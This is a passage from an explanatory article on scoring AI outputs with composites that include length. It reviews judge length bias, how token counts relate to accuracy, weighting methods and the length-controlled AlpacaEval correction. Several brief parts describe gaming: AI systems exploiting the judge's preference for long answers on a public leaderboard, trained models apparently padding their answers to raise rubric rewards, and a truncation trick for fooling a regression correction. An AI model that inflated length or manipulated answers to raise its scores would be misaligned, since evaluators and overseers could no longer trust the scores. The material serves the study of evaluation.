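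Judges may have a legitimate reason for favoring longer answers more often than humans do. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that length and content vary together in their data, so judges might be responding to useful content that annotators overlooked. The pairs that annotators called ties are more informative. When the judge did not also call a tie, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with language averages from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A judge unaffected by length would pick the longer answer about half the time. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so some of these ties may hide small differences in quality, but explaining a split of more than two to one would require a lot of overlooked quality, nearly all of it in the longer answers.

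### Whether more tokens go with correct results

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of a biased judge, because scoring against an answer key doesn't reward length. But length is still confounded with difficulty, since hard tasks take more tokens and fail more often.

Suppose a model gets an easy question right 90% of the time when it writes 500 tokens and 95% of the time when it writes 1,000. On a hard question, it succeeds 20% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 30% of the time with 8,000. Extra tokens help on both questions, but when the answers are pooled, the long ones are mostly wrong and the short ones mostly right. Longer answers can therefore be less accurate across tasks even when extra tokens improve accuracy within each task. Even within a task, it matters whether the experimenter changed the number of tokens or only recorded it, because a model that has made a mistake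 may write more as a result.

Most of the recent evidence against token counts as a measure of quality comes from records of how many tokens models used. In a study of software repair by Bai and colleagues, which covered 500 tasks, success rates were lower on tasks that used more tokens, and this held for different models. The agents also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, by under half a million for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably detect tasks they cannot solve, so they keep retrying and rereading.

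Adjusting for difficulty is hard. The benchmark includes experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a person, but these had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens that the agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Comparing only tasks with the same expert rating would therefore still mix tasks that were easy for the agent with tasks that were hard for it.

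Repeated runs of the same task remove this difficulty. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each task from cheapest to most expensive. Success rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. These results lend some support to rewarding length, since the cheapest run seems to have stopped too early on some tasks, but none to paying extra for the most expensive run.

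The evidence against rewarding length is stronger in mathematical reasoning, where shorter attempts at the same question tend to be more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) had models answer each question several times and measured the reasoning in each attempt, leaving out attempts that never finished. Choosing the attempt with the shortest reasoning instead of a random one raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by between 2.2 and 15.7 percentage points on average. The difference between the shortest and longest attempts reached 34.5 points. Question difficulty cannot explain these differences, because every comparison is between attempts at the same question. But the study did not control the length of the attempts, so long reasoning may introduce errors, or a model that has already made an error may keep reasoning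 to try to fix it. A token component would favour the wrong attempts in either case, but the distinction matters to anyone hoping to improve a model by making it stop sooner.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, also recorded token counts without setting a token budget. They tested eight versions of open reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science questions, with 25 answers to each question. For each combination of model and question set, they sorted the answers into five groups by length and correlated length with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged −0.59 and was negative in 29 of the 32 combinations. Each coefficient is calculated from only five averages, which makes extreme values common. If a group pools answers to different questions, differences in question difficulty will also explain some of the pattern.

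The three exceptions all involve one model, GPT-OSS-120B, at its lowest reasoning setting, where longer answers were more accurate (correlations of 0.50, 0.68 and 0.87). At the highest setting, the same model's correlations ran from −0.76 to −0.97. This pattern would fit if some reasoning helps and too much does not. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes the same pattern for a fixed question, where accuracy rises as answers get longer and then falls when the reasoning becomes excessive.

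Chen and colleagues propose a replacement for the token count. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and they read a provisional prediction at every layer. They count a token as "deep-thinking" if the prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The share of such tokens in an answer had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, and the correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations. Selecting answers by this share matched or beat the usual majority vote with about half the computation. The share is also a proxy, but it doesn't automatically rise when an answer gets longer. Its main drawback for scoring is that it requires access to the model's internal layers, which companies that sell models through an API don't normally provide.

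Comparisons between models are the least informative, because models differ in many ways besides how many tokens they use. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) found that, among several tool-using models, those with more output tokens were less accurate, and concluded that unnecessary tokens directly degrade performance. But a weak model that keeps choosing the wrong tool would also use more tokens and be less accurate, even if the extra tokens did no harm. Bai and colleagues found that models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, except for Kimi-K2, which was the most expensive and the least accurate of the eight.

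Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied the training or the programming language and measured both token counts and accuracy. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* trained a model to prefer shorter answers, without telling it which answers were correct. The answers became shorter and accuracy stayed relatively high, which means many of the removed tokens had contributed little. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) had agents solve programming problems in different languages. They used the most output tokens in OCaml and the fewest in Python, while accuracy barely changed, except that one model, Gemma, did much worse in OCaml. A composite score with a token component would have given agents credit for choosing OCaml.

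*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) varied the style of the prompt. When the prompt included worked examples, the models imitated them, and many of their correct answers contained around 100 reasoning tokens. Without examples, the lengths varied much more, and beyond a certain point the longer answers were less accurate. Worked examples change the content of the reasoning as well as its length, so this experiment doesn't show that the number of tokens caused the difference in accuracy.

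Anthropic's 80% is the most striking figure on the other side. If it describes a linear relation, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it varied the tokens or only recorded them, or whether it compared questions, runs or versions of the system. It seems unlikely that it compared individual questions, because differences in difficulty would then have worked against such a strong positive relation. If it compared versions of the system with larger and smaller token budgets, the result is plausible and valuable, but it doesn't imply that the longer of two answers from the same version is more likely to be right.

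The 90.2% gain comes from a deliberate change that involved more than tokens. The larger system also had several agents working at once, each with its own working memory. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the gain came with nearly four times the tokens. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did. It expects multi-agent systems to help less with most coding work, which is harder to divide into independent parts than research is. Web search may be unusual in how directly extra effort produces extra findings.

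Comparing people requires the same care as comparing models. In the JetBrains study, Agarwal and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with that engineer's other weeks, which removes lasting differences in role and habits. Weeks with twice the token use had about 10% more commits, or recorded code changes. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. The engineers chose how much to use the agents, and commits measure the amount of work, not whether it is correct. Some of the apparent excess may also have been useful, since in 89% of technical staff's evaluations of a coding agent, they had used it that week for tasks other than writing code. Still, a manager who ranked engineers by tokens would mostly be ranking how heavily they rely on agents.

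### Cause, company and impression

Effective importance can't show whether length produces quality, accompanies something else, or only impresses the judge. These cases differ in what happens when someone changes the length but keeps the task the same.

Extra work can improve an answer, as an example from Anthropic shows. Anthropic asked its systems to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed to find the answer, while the multi-agent system divided the companies up and succeeded. Shortening either the search or the final list would lose names, so the longer output deserves a higher score here if its names are correct. Counting correct names would be better still, because invented names would add nothing to the score.

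*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found a negative correlation between token count and accuracy on its puzzles, but length did not necessarily cause the failures. Harder puzzles led to both more tokens and fewer correct solutions. Token count had almost no correlation (−0.05) with a separate measure of reasoning efficiency, which suggests that long reasoning was neither better nor worse organised than short reasoning. A composite score that penalised or rewarded tokens in this setting would therefore mostly penalise or reward outputs for the difficulty of their puzzles. Comparing outputs on the same puzzle avoids both errors.

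Hu and colleagues give an example in which extra length affected the judge's preference but not people's. The instruction was to decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer that was several hundred words longer than the alternative, whereas people chose the shorter one because such a simple question didn't need a long answer. When Hu and colleagues replaced the short alternative with one about as long as the redundant answer, GPT-4 and people made the same choice. Shortening the redundant answer would have pleased its readers but lowered its score. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, but the judges in PRIMEAPE behaved similarly when people saw a tie.

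Useful and useless length can occur in the same output. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* follows the word "Wait" through one model's reasoning on one problem. At token 103, it introduces a small correction that helps. At token 575, it marks confusion. At token 1,273, the model uses it to question a step it has already confirmed, and generates another 700 tokens rechecking it. Each "Wait" adds the same amount to the token count, and the rechecking adds 700 times as much.

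## The view that better weights are the remedy

A tester who accepts that length carries some information about quality still has to decide how much it should count. Supporters of better weighting think composite scores go wrong because designers seldom make that decision deliberately. A developer who has to release one of two versions, or train a model on one reward, needs a single number, and any way of combining several measurements into one implies weights. A plain average implies equal weights, and leaving length out gives it a weight of zero. On this view, designers should choose weights openly and then check that they have the intended effect.

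The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi made a similar complaint about national indices in a 2009 report that Paruolo and colleagues quote. They wrote that designers usually publish their weights but rarely state or defend the value judgements behind them.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. The invented benchmark gave accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.5 and each thousand tokens a weight of 0.2, so a thousand extra tokens add as much to the score as 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of accuracy. An answer that gets four fewer facts right out of ten can get the same score as another by running 1,000 tokens longer, which costs two cents at $20 per million output tokens. Few designers would agree to that trade if someone described it to them this way.

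The same arithmetic can be used to choose a weight from an acceptable trade-off. If a designer would give up at most 0.02 of accuracy for a thousand more tokens, the weight on length should be 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 per thousand tokens. With the spreads used earlier and uncorrelated components, length would then account for about 7% of the score's variance instead of 97%.

Normalisation changes the exchange rate between tokens and accuracy even when the weights stay the same. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, a thousand tokens are worth only 0.083 of accuracy under min-max normalisation, and 0.027 if the designer standardises all the components. In the batch with the 48,200-token answer, the min-max figure drops to 0.008. Readers can't work out these rates from the published weights alone. It would be more useful to publish the rate, in tokens and points of accuracy, and to fix the scale before looking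 at the outputs.

### Expert weights and equal weights

One common way to set weights is to give each expert 100 points to divide among the components. Paruolo and colleagues object that the experts are judging importance, but their points become exchange rates between components when the scores are added up. An expert who gives accuracy 50 points and length 20 probably means that accuracy matters more, and is unlikely to have thought about how many tokens should make up for a wrong answer.

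In *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (2005), Bennett and Ben-Simon tested expert weights on e-rater, an essay-marking program from the Educational Testing Service. Ten writing specialists, split into two committees, weighted the program's measurements according to what they thought mattered in good writing. The committees' initial weights were closer to each other than to the weights derived from human marks by regression. Only one committee then saw the regression weights, and it moved its own towards them.

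The informed committee's weights produced scores that behaved much like the regression scores. The uninformed committee's weights produced scores that matched human marks less often, and a student's scores on two different essays were less correlated than human marks were. If human markers reward length, neither result proves those weights were worse. Scores that disagree with the markers might be better, and human marks might be consistent across essays partly because students who write a lot on one topic tend to write a lot on the next. Bennett and Ben-Simon recommend starting from the fitted weights and letting experts adjust them only somewhat.

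In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the statistician Howard Wainer argued that simple weights, such as equal ones, often predict new cases about as well as fitted weights. Fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample they come from, and moderate changes in weights often make little difference to the composite. For example, if two standardised components have a correlation of 0.5, doubling the weight of one produces a composite that still has a correlation of 0.98 with the equally weighted version.

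That defence requires every component to count in the right direction, and the right direction for length is in dispute. If longer reasoning tends to be wrong, as it did in several of the mathematics experiments, a positive weight on tokens makes the score worse, however sensible the other weights are.

Equal weighting also rewards duplication. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, illustrate this with two answers about longer opening hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Similarly, a composite with separate components for the number of words, headings and examples would reward length three times, and the equal weights would make this hard to see.

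### Fitting weights to data

Regression derives weights from human judgements, as Page did with teachers' grades, so no one has to set them. If people reward length, or something correlated with it, regression will give length a high weight.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) scored Amazon software reviews on five criteria in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*. A small language model graded expertise, specificity, consistency and clarity of sentiment, and a program counted words to measure the fifth, length. When they used regression to predict each review's number of "helpful" votes, length received 79% of the total weight. Expertise and specificity received negative weights, so a review that showed more expertise would score lower than an otherwise identical one.

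Bang and colleagues propose a different method, UniScore, which compares the reviews with the most votes to those with the fewest and gives more weight to criteria whose scores differ more between the two groups. Expertise and specificity got positive weights of 0.17 and 0.18, but length still got 0.47. On reviews that weren't used to fit either method, UniScore's rank correlation with votes was about 0.43, compared with 0.38 for regression. Regression did slightly better on ordinary correlation, at 0.22 compared with 0.19 or less for UniScore.

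UniScore's weights look more reasonable, but they come from the same votes. A weight of 0.47 for length may be right if readers vote for long reviews because they are useful, but if readers vote for them because they look thorough, both methods reproduce their mistake. Length may also affect the score more than 0.47 suggests, because Bang and colleagues scaled word counts to spread across the full range from 1 to 5, while they say grades from language models often cluster around the middle.

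Regression can overweight length even when the people providing the ratings ignore it. In a hypothetical case, ratings depend only on true accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length. Half of the variance in the judge model's accuracy grades reflects true accuracy, and the rest is noise. Regression on the standardised grade and length would then assign weights of 0.61 to the grade and 0.29 to length. Length receives weight because it helps predict the true accuracy that the grade measures poorly. Those weights are the best for predicting the ratings, but they would also raise an answer's score if someone padded it. Composites that combine token counts with quality grades are especially prone to this problem because a program can count tokens almost perfectly, while quality is hard to grade.

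Principal component analysis needs no human ratings. It sets the weights to maximise the composite's variance, with the sum of their squares fixed. In the invented benchmark with raw token counts and uncorrelated components, it would put all the weight on length because length varies most. Standardising the components doesn't necessarily help. In the version where longer answers get higher marks, length again gets the largest weight because it is correlated with both other components.

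Paruolo and colleagues object that weights chosen this way have nothing to do with what the designers value and are hard to explain. They cite an index of product market regulation whose designers gave up the method for a simpler one. The objection is especially strong for AI outputs, because a model's verbosity can vary widely for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Solving for the intended importance

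A designer who wants to control effective importance, as opposed to exchange rates, can work backwards from a target. Paruolo and colleagues call this the inverse problem. With standardised components and roughly linear relations, the calculation is short. Let R be the table of correlations between components and w the list of weights. The covariance of the score with each component is then the corresponding entry of Rw. Effective importance is proportional to the square of that covariance, so the designer sets each entry equal to the square root of the desired importance and solves

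Rw = g, which gives w = R⁻¹g

where g is the list of square roots. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1. Only one set of weights meets the target, so if any of them is negative, no set of positive weights will do.

The table applies this to the invented benchmark with standardised components. Length correlates at 0.5 with accuracy and 0.3 with style, and accuracy and style are uncorrelated. Each cell gives the figures for accuracy, style and length, in that order.

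| How the designer sets the weights | Weights | Effective importance |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.37, 0.70 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.36, 0.22, 0.42 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.79 |
| Solving for equal importance | 0.41, 0.44, 0.15 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 |
| Solving for importance in the ratio 5:3:2 | 0.62, 0.47, −0.09 | 0.62, 0.37, 0.25 |

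In the last row, the designer wants length to matter two fifths as much as accuracy, which is possible only by subtracting points for length. Even with a weight of zero, length would matter more than half as much as accuracy once style had its intended share, because longer answers get better marks for both accuracy and style. The resulting score still tends to rise with length across the batch, but it ranks the longer of two answers lower when their accuracy and style are equal, which would be hard to explain if the designer had described length as a positive feature.

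The same difficulty arises with real indices. Paruolo and colleagues studied six and, for five of them, looked for weights that would give the components their declared importances. They left out the 2010 Human Development Index, which multiplies its components instead of adding them and was already well balanced. The solution needed at least one negative weight for four of the five: two university rankings, the 2009 Human Development Index and an index of African governance. The components of one of those rankings, from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, had an average correlation of only 0.24, so non-negative weights can fail to give the declared importances even without the strong correlations found in the Human Development Index.

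Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights, and those weights look odd. The designers wanted two components, sustainable use of resources and a sustainable world, to matter equally, but they would have had to weight the first at 0.16 and the second at 0.41.

In these calculations, Paruolo and colleagues assume that designers mean their weights as statements of importance. A designer who means them as exchange rates can consistently accept a gap between weight and effective importance, because effective importance measures something else, a component's share of the variance. For a length component, the exchange rate seems better to choose, since a designer can judge whether a thousand tokens should ever make up for a wrong fact. It's much harder to decide what share of the variance length should have, and that share changes with the batch. Effective importance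 is more useful afterwards, for checking whether the chosen rate has had unexpected results.

In May 2026, Beauducel and Kock proposed "purely analytic composites" for designers who, by contrast, want each component's contribution to stay fixed whatever the data look like. They start from the problem in the dean's example, where standardised components with equal weights still contributed unequally because some were more closely correlated with the rest. In the table above, equal weights give length nearly twice the effective importance of style.

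Beauducel and Kock correct for this by multiplying the standardised components, z, by the inverse of their correlation matrix before applying the intended weights, W:

c = zR⁻¹W / √(W′R⁻¹W)

The denominator gives the composite, c, a standard deviation of 1. Each component's correlation with c is then proportional to its entry in W, so equal entries produce equal correlations. A designer who wants to specify shares of variance instead has to enter the square roots of those shares. In a simulation with five components, the correction kept the contributions in the intended proportions no matter how much the correlations between pairs of components varied.

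For standardised components, this is the same algebra as the inverse problem, so it can also produce negative weights. Beauducel and Kock don't discuss that possibility. They suggest using their composites for exchange-traded funds, where the holdings should match a stated strategy, and argue that chance features of the data shouldn't alter weights justified in advance. In an AI benchmark, though, the correction would change the trade-off between length and accuracy every time a new model changed the correlations. Two editions of the benchmark could then rank the same pair of answers differently, even if the declared importances stayed the same.

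### Weights for each task

Every method so far has applied one set of weights to all tasks. But a word limit might be essential in a request for a 50-word summary and irrelevant in a request for a proof. In October 2026, Yang, Pan and colleagues published Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), which sets new weights for each request.

In ICW, a judge model marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. Before that, another language model reads the request and compares the criteria two at a time. Its instructions define importance as scoring weight, so a response must lose more credit for failing a more important criterion. This definition addresses the exchange rates between criteria much more directly than a request to divide 100 points among them does. The instructions also tell the model to rank duplicates and vague, catch-all criteria below specific, distinct ones.

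The model compares each pair of criteria in both orders, as the PRIMEAPE judges did. If it picks the same criterion both times, ICW records that criterion as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. Otherwise, ICW records a tie. ICW puts these ratios in a matrix and takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, as in the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method from the 1970s. These are the positive weights that best fit all the comparisons together by that method's standard. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model reviews them once, and ICW adopts the revised set only if it is more consistent.

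In an example from Yang and colleagues, someone asks for the capital of France, and a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats a bare "Paris" under equal weights. Suppose ICW is applied to a rubric with just those three criteria, and the model ranks correctness first and the other two equal. With α = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But if the rubric had four equally minor criteria and the wrong answer met them all, it would win by 4/7 to 3/7. A larger α would prevent that, but a rubric with enough minor criteria would bring the problem back. Any finite ratio between weights has this weakness, which is why some designers prefer gates.

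Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six sets of paired answers with known preferences. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer received the better score, counting ties as half. The third column gives the best result among seven other weighting methods.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Best other method | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
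| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat questions | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat questions | 80.5 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 75.6 | 76.2 |

The headline gain of 5.79% is a relative improvement on the last benchmark. ICW gained 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights, and 0.2 to 1.3 over the best alternative. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold for reviewing comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may have helped produce the smallest gains. The advantage over equal weights is more convincing because it also appeared when four other models did the weighting.

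The choice of judge mattered more than the weights. On JudgeBench, equal weights gave 58.9% accuracy when GPT-4.1-mini marked the criteria and 80.2% when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. ICW raised those figures by only 1.8 and 2.8 points. Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more by paying for a better judge first.

ICW also uses many tokens. A rubric with K criteria needs K(K − 1) comparisons per round, so 10 criteria need 90 and 20 need 380. With GPT-4.1 making the comparisons, the average request used about 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens and 1,400 to 3,000 output tokens, depending on the benchmark. Models that reason before answering produced far more output, up to 53,000 tokens per request for GLM-5.1. The weights depend only on the request and the rubric, so an evaluator who compares many answers to the same request needs to set them only once. For a single pair of short answers,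 setting the weights could easily use more tokens than writing the answers.

The strongest rival on average, RRD-WU, does not use importance and instead reduces the weight of criteria that the same answers tend to meet. This addresses correlation. ICW sets its weights without using any answers, so it can detect that two criteria overlap in meaning, but not that the longest answer tends to meet both of two unrelated criteria.

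### Length that reaches the score indirectly

In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, e-rater developers Attali and Burstein (2006) point out that a program that looks only at essay length can agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another. They consider such a program plainly invalid, so for them agreement with markers can't be enough to justify a set of weights.

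The version of e-rater that Bennett and Ben-Simon describe had 12 measurements, one of which was the number of words. The developers usually set the weights by regression, but they could change a weight to zero if the result made no sense. They fixed the weight of length by judgement to keep it from having too much influence. This is a sensible compromise, since it relies on human marks except where they are suspect.

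Attali and Burstein don't include word count among their measurements, which they designed to be fairly independent of length. Longer essays contain more errors, so e-rater divides the number of errors by the number of words. To score organisation, it compares the essay with a five-paragraph plan and gives no credit for main points beyond the third.

Even if the weight of the word count were set to zero, longer essays would still have an advantage through two of e-rater's other measurements. The first is the error rate. Many essays have no errors of a given type, which makes the rates awkward to analyse, so e-rater adds 1 to every error count before dividing by the number of words. A flawless 100-word essay therefore gets the same adjusted rate (1/100) as a 400-word essay with three errors (4/400). The second is how well a writer develops ideas, which e-rater measures by the average length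 of the passages that make up the argument.

Judged components have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A weight applies to a whole component, so reducing the weight on an accuracy grade reduces the influence of accuracy as well as that of the judge's preference for long answers. In the invented benchmark, length kept an effective importance of 0.34 even after the designer had removed the length term.

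ICW's training experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Yang and colleagues trained three small models using rubric scores as the reward, with no separate length term. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval with and without a statistical adjustment for length. For Qwen2.5-7B, training with equal weights raised the unadjusted win rate by 12.5 points but the adjusted one by only 3.8. With ICW, the gains were 15.0 and 7.6 points. The most likely explanation is that the models learned to write longer answers, although Yang and colleagues don't report the lengths.

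Better weights did seem to help. For all three models, a larger share of the gain in win rate remained after the adjustment with ICW than with equal weights. One possible reason is that minor criteria are easy to satisfy by adding material, so giving them less weight means extra material raises the score less. But even with ICW, about half of Qwen2.5-7B's gain disappeared, though at least three quarters remained for the other two models.

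A designer can cancel the remaining influence of length by giving it a negative weight. In the invented benchmark, with standardised components and weights of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for style, a weight of −0.34 on length would bring the correlation between length and score to zero. It would also deduct the same number of points for an extra 1,000 tokens whether they were necessary or padding.

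## The view that length should be removed statistically

The weight of −0.34 that cancelled the influence of length in the invented benchmark came from the data, so nobody had to decide how many points a longer answer should lose. Supporters of statistical control would set every length correction this way. They agree that judge models favour long answers, but they would keep the judge because, unlike a word count, it can detect a false claim or a missing step. They would then estimate how much length contributes to the judge's verdicts and subtract that amount.

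The correction happens after scoring, so it works even with a judge that the evaluator can't modify, such as a rented commercial model. The evaluator can fit a regression to the judge's verdicts with standard software. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this approach with methods that train a reward model to predict length and quality together and then separate the two.

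### Subtracting a fitted line

The simplest version fits a straight line to scores and lengths. If y is the score and ℓ the length, the line's slope is b = Cov(y, ℓ)/Var(ℓ), and the adjusted score is

y′ = y − b(ℓ − ℓ₀)

where ℓ₀ is a reference length at which an output keeps its original score. Changing ℓ₀ raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the ranking. The covariance of the adjusted score with length is Cov(y, ℓ) − b Var(ℓ), which is zero by the definition of b. In the invented benchmark without a length term, the covariance was 0.34 and the variance of length was 1. The slope is therefore 0.34, and subtracting the line is the same as giving length a weight of −0.34.

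Subtracting a fitted line removes only the linear relation between score and length. If a judge rewards added length only up to a few hundred words, the adjusted scores will still depend on length. An evaluator can instead subtract the average score of outputs of similar length, E[y | ℓ]. Every length group then has the same average adjusted score, and the effective importance of length falls to zero.

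Post-hoc reward calibration, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, applies this idea to reward models. It treats a reward as the sum of the true reward and a bias that depends on length, estimates the bias from the rewards of outputs of similar length, and subtracts it. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the average gain was 3.11 points across 33 reward models. The gain depends partly on the test set, because the same subtraction would make the reward models less accurate if the better answer were nearly always the longer one.

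### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order in which the judge saw the two answers, but they did not originally correct for length, because people and the judge had shown a similar preference for long answers in the data they examined. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that AI systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

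In the version that Dubois and colleagues corrected, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own for each of 805 instructions. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length.

They treat length as a mediator, meaning something through which the choice of model affects the verdict. A model can win directly, because its answers are good, or indirectly, because they are long. To separate the two effects, they fit a logistic regression:

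P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/σ_Δ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. The first term is the general difference in strength between the model, m, and the baseline, b. In the length term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, σ_Δ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. In the last term, γₓ measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty matters in this comparison.

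The function tanh is nearly linear near zero and stays between −1 and 1, so extra length has diminishing returns. If two models are equally strong, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other has a 68% chance of winning. The chance is 72% at two standard deviations and 73% at three.

The length-controlled win rate drops the length term and averages what remains over the instructions:

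100 × E[logistic(θₘ − θ_b + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ)]

If the model in the example were weaker, with θₘ − θ_b = −0.5, and all its answers were one standard deviation longer, its raw win rate would be 57% and its length-controlled win rate would be 38%.

This formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models changes a win rate of 38% to 62%. Dividing win rates by length would generally break both properties. Dubois and colleagues can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, although the judge compared each model only with the baseline.

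The fitting takes two stages. The first estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together, with ψₘ − ψ_b fixed at 1. The second keeps those difficulties and estimates the other three parameters separately for each model. With 120 models and 805 instructions, this means estimating 1,165 parameters from 96,600 comparisons. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others.

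Separate fits have a drawback, however. The regression can detect a length effect only if the difference in length varies from one instruction to the next. Suppose a model's answers are on average 1,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 250. Most values of Δ/σ_Δ then lie between 2 and 6, where tanh is between 0.96 and 1. The length term is nearly constant, so the regression can hardly separate it from the model's general strength. A consistently wordy model could therefore keep much of the advantage that the correction is meant to remove.

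### Deliberate truncation

A developer could also exploit a simple regression. Suppose the developer cuts every answer down to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers would lose and the full-length ones would win. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the model would nearly always win at equal length.

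Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which length control raised to 25.9%. They then added a weak regularisation penalty on φ, which keeps the estimate small unless the data strongly support a large one. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model first and uses length to explain only what is left. This lowered the win rate to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on models whose answers had not been manipulated.

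A win rate of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure. But three versions of GPT-4 on the same leaderboard had length-controlled win rates between 30.2% and 38.1% with their answers intact, so truncation would have been a poor strategy for anyone with access to GPT-4.

### Tests of the AlpacaEval correction

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a prompt could change the results by asking six models to answer normally, with as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The table gives the win rates of the concise and detailed versions in per cent.

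| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 | 4.5 to 6.8 |

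For the baseline model, the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank from 41.4 points to 9.7. For Mixtral, the prompts no longer made a difference. The other models still did better when they gave more detail, and for Alpaca 7B the ratio of the detailed win rate to the concise one rose slightly, from 1.45 to 1.51. The remaining gap may be legitimate, because a model that tries to be concise may leave out something important, and a good correction should preserve the resulting loss in score.

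The main evidence that the corrected scores are better, and not just less sensitive to length, comes from comparing them with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's rating. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after length control. The improvement is suggestive but not conclusive, since a resampling test gave a p-value of 0.07.

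Two other corrections did less well. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other calculates separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then averages them.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
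| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The last method is easy to cheat because it gives both groups equal weight, even if one is much smaller. If a developer truncated 800 answers, which all lost, and left five longer ones that all won, the raw win rate would be 0.6%, but the average of the two groups' win rates would be 50%.

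On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction mostly helped commercial models, whose answers tended to be shorter. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, with answers averaging 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049. An open model built on Mistral, averaging 2,616 characters, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

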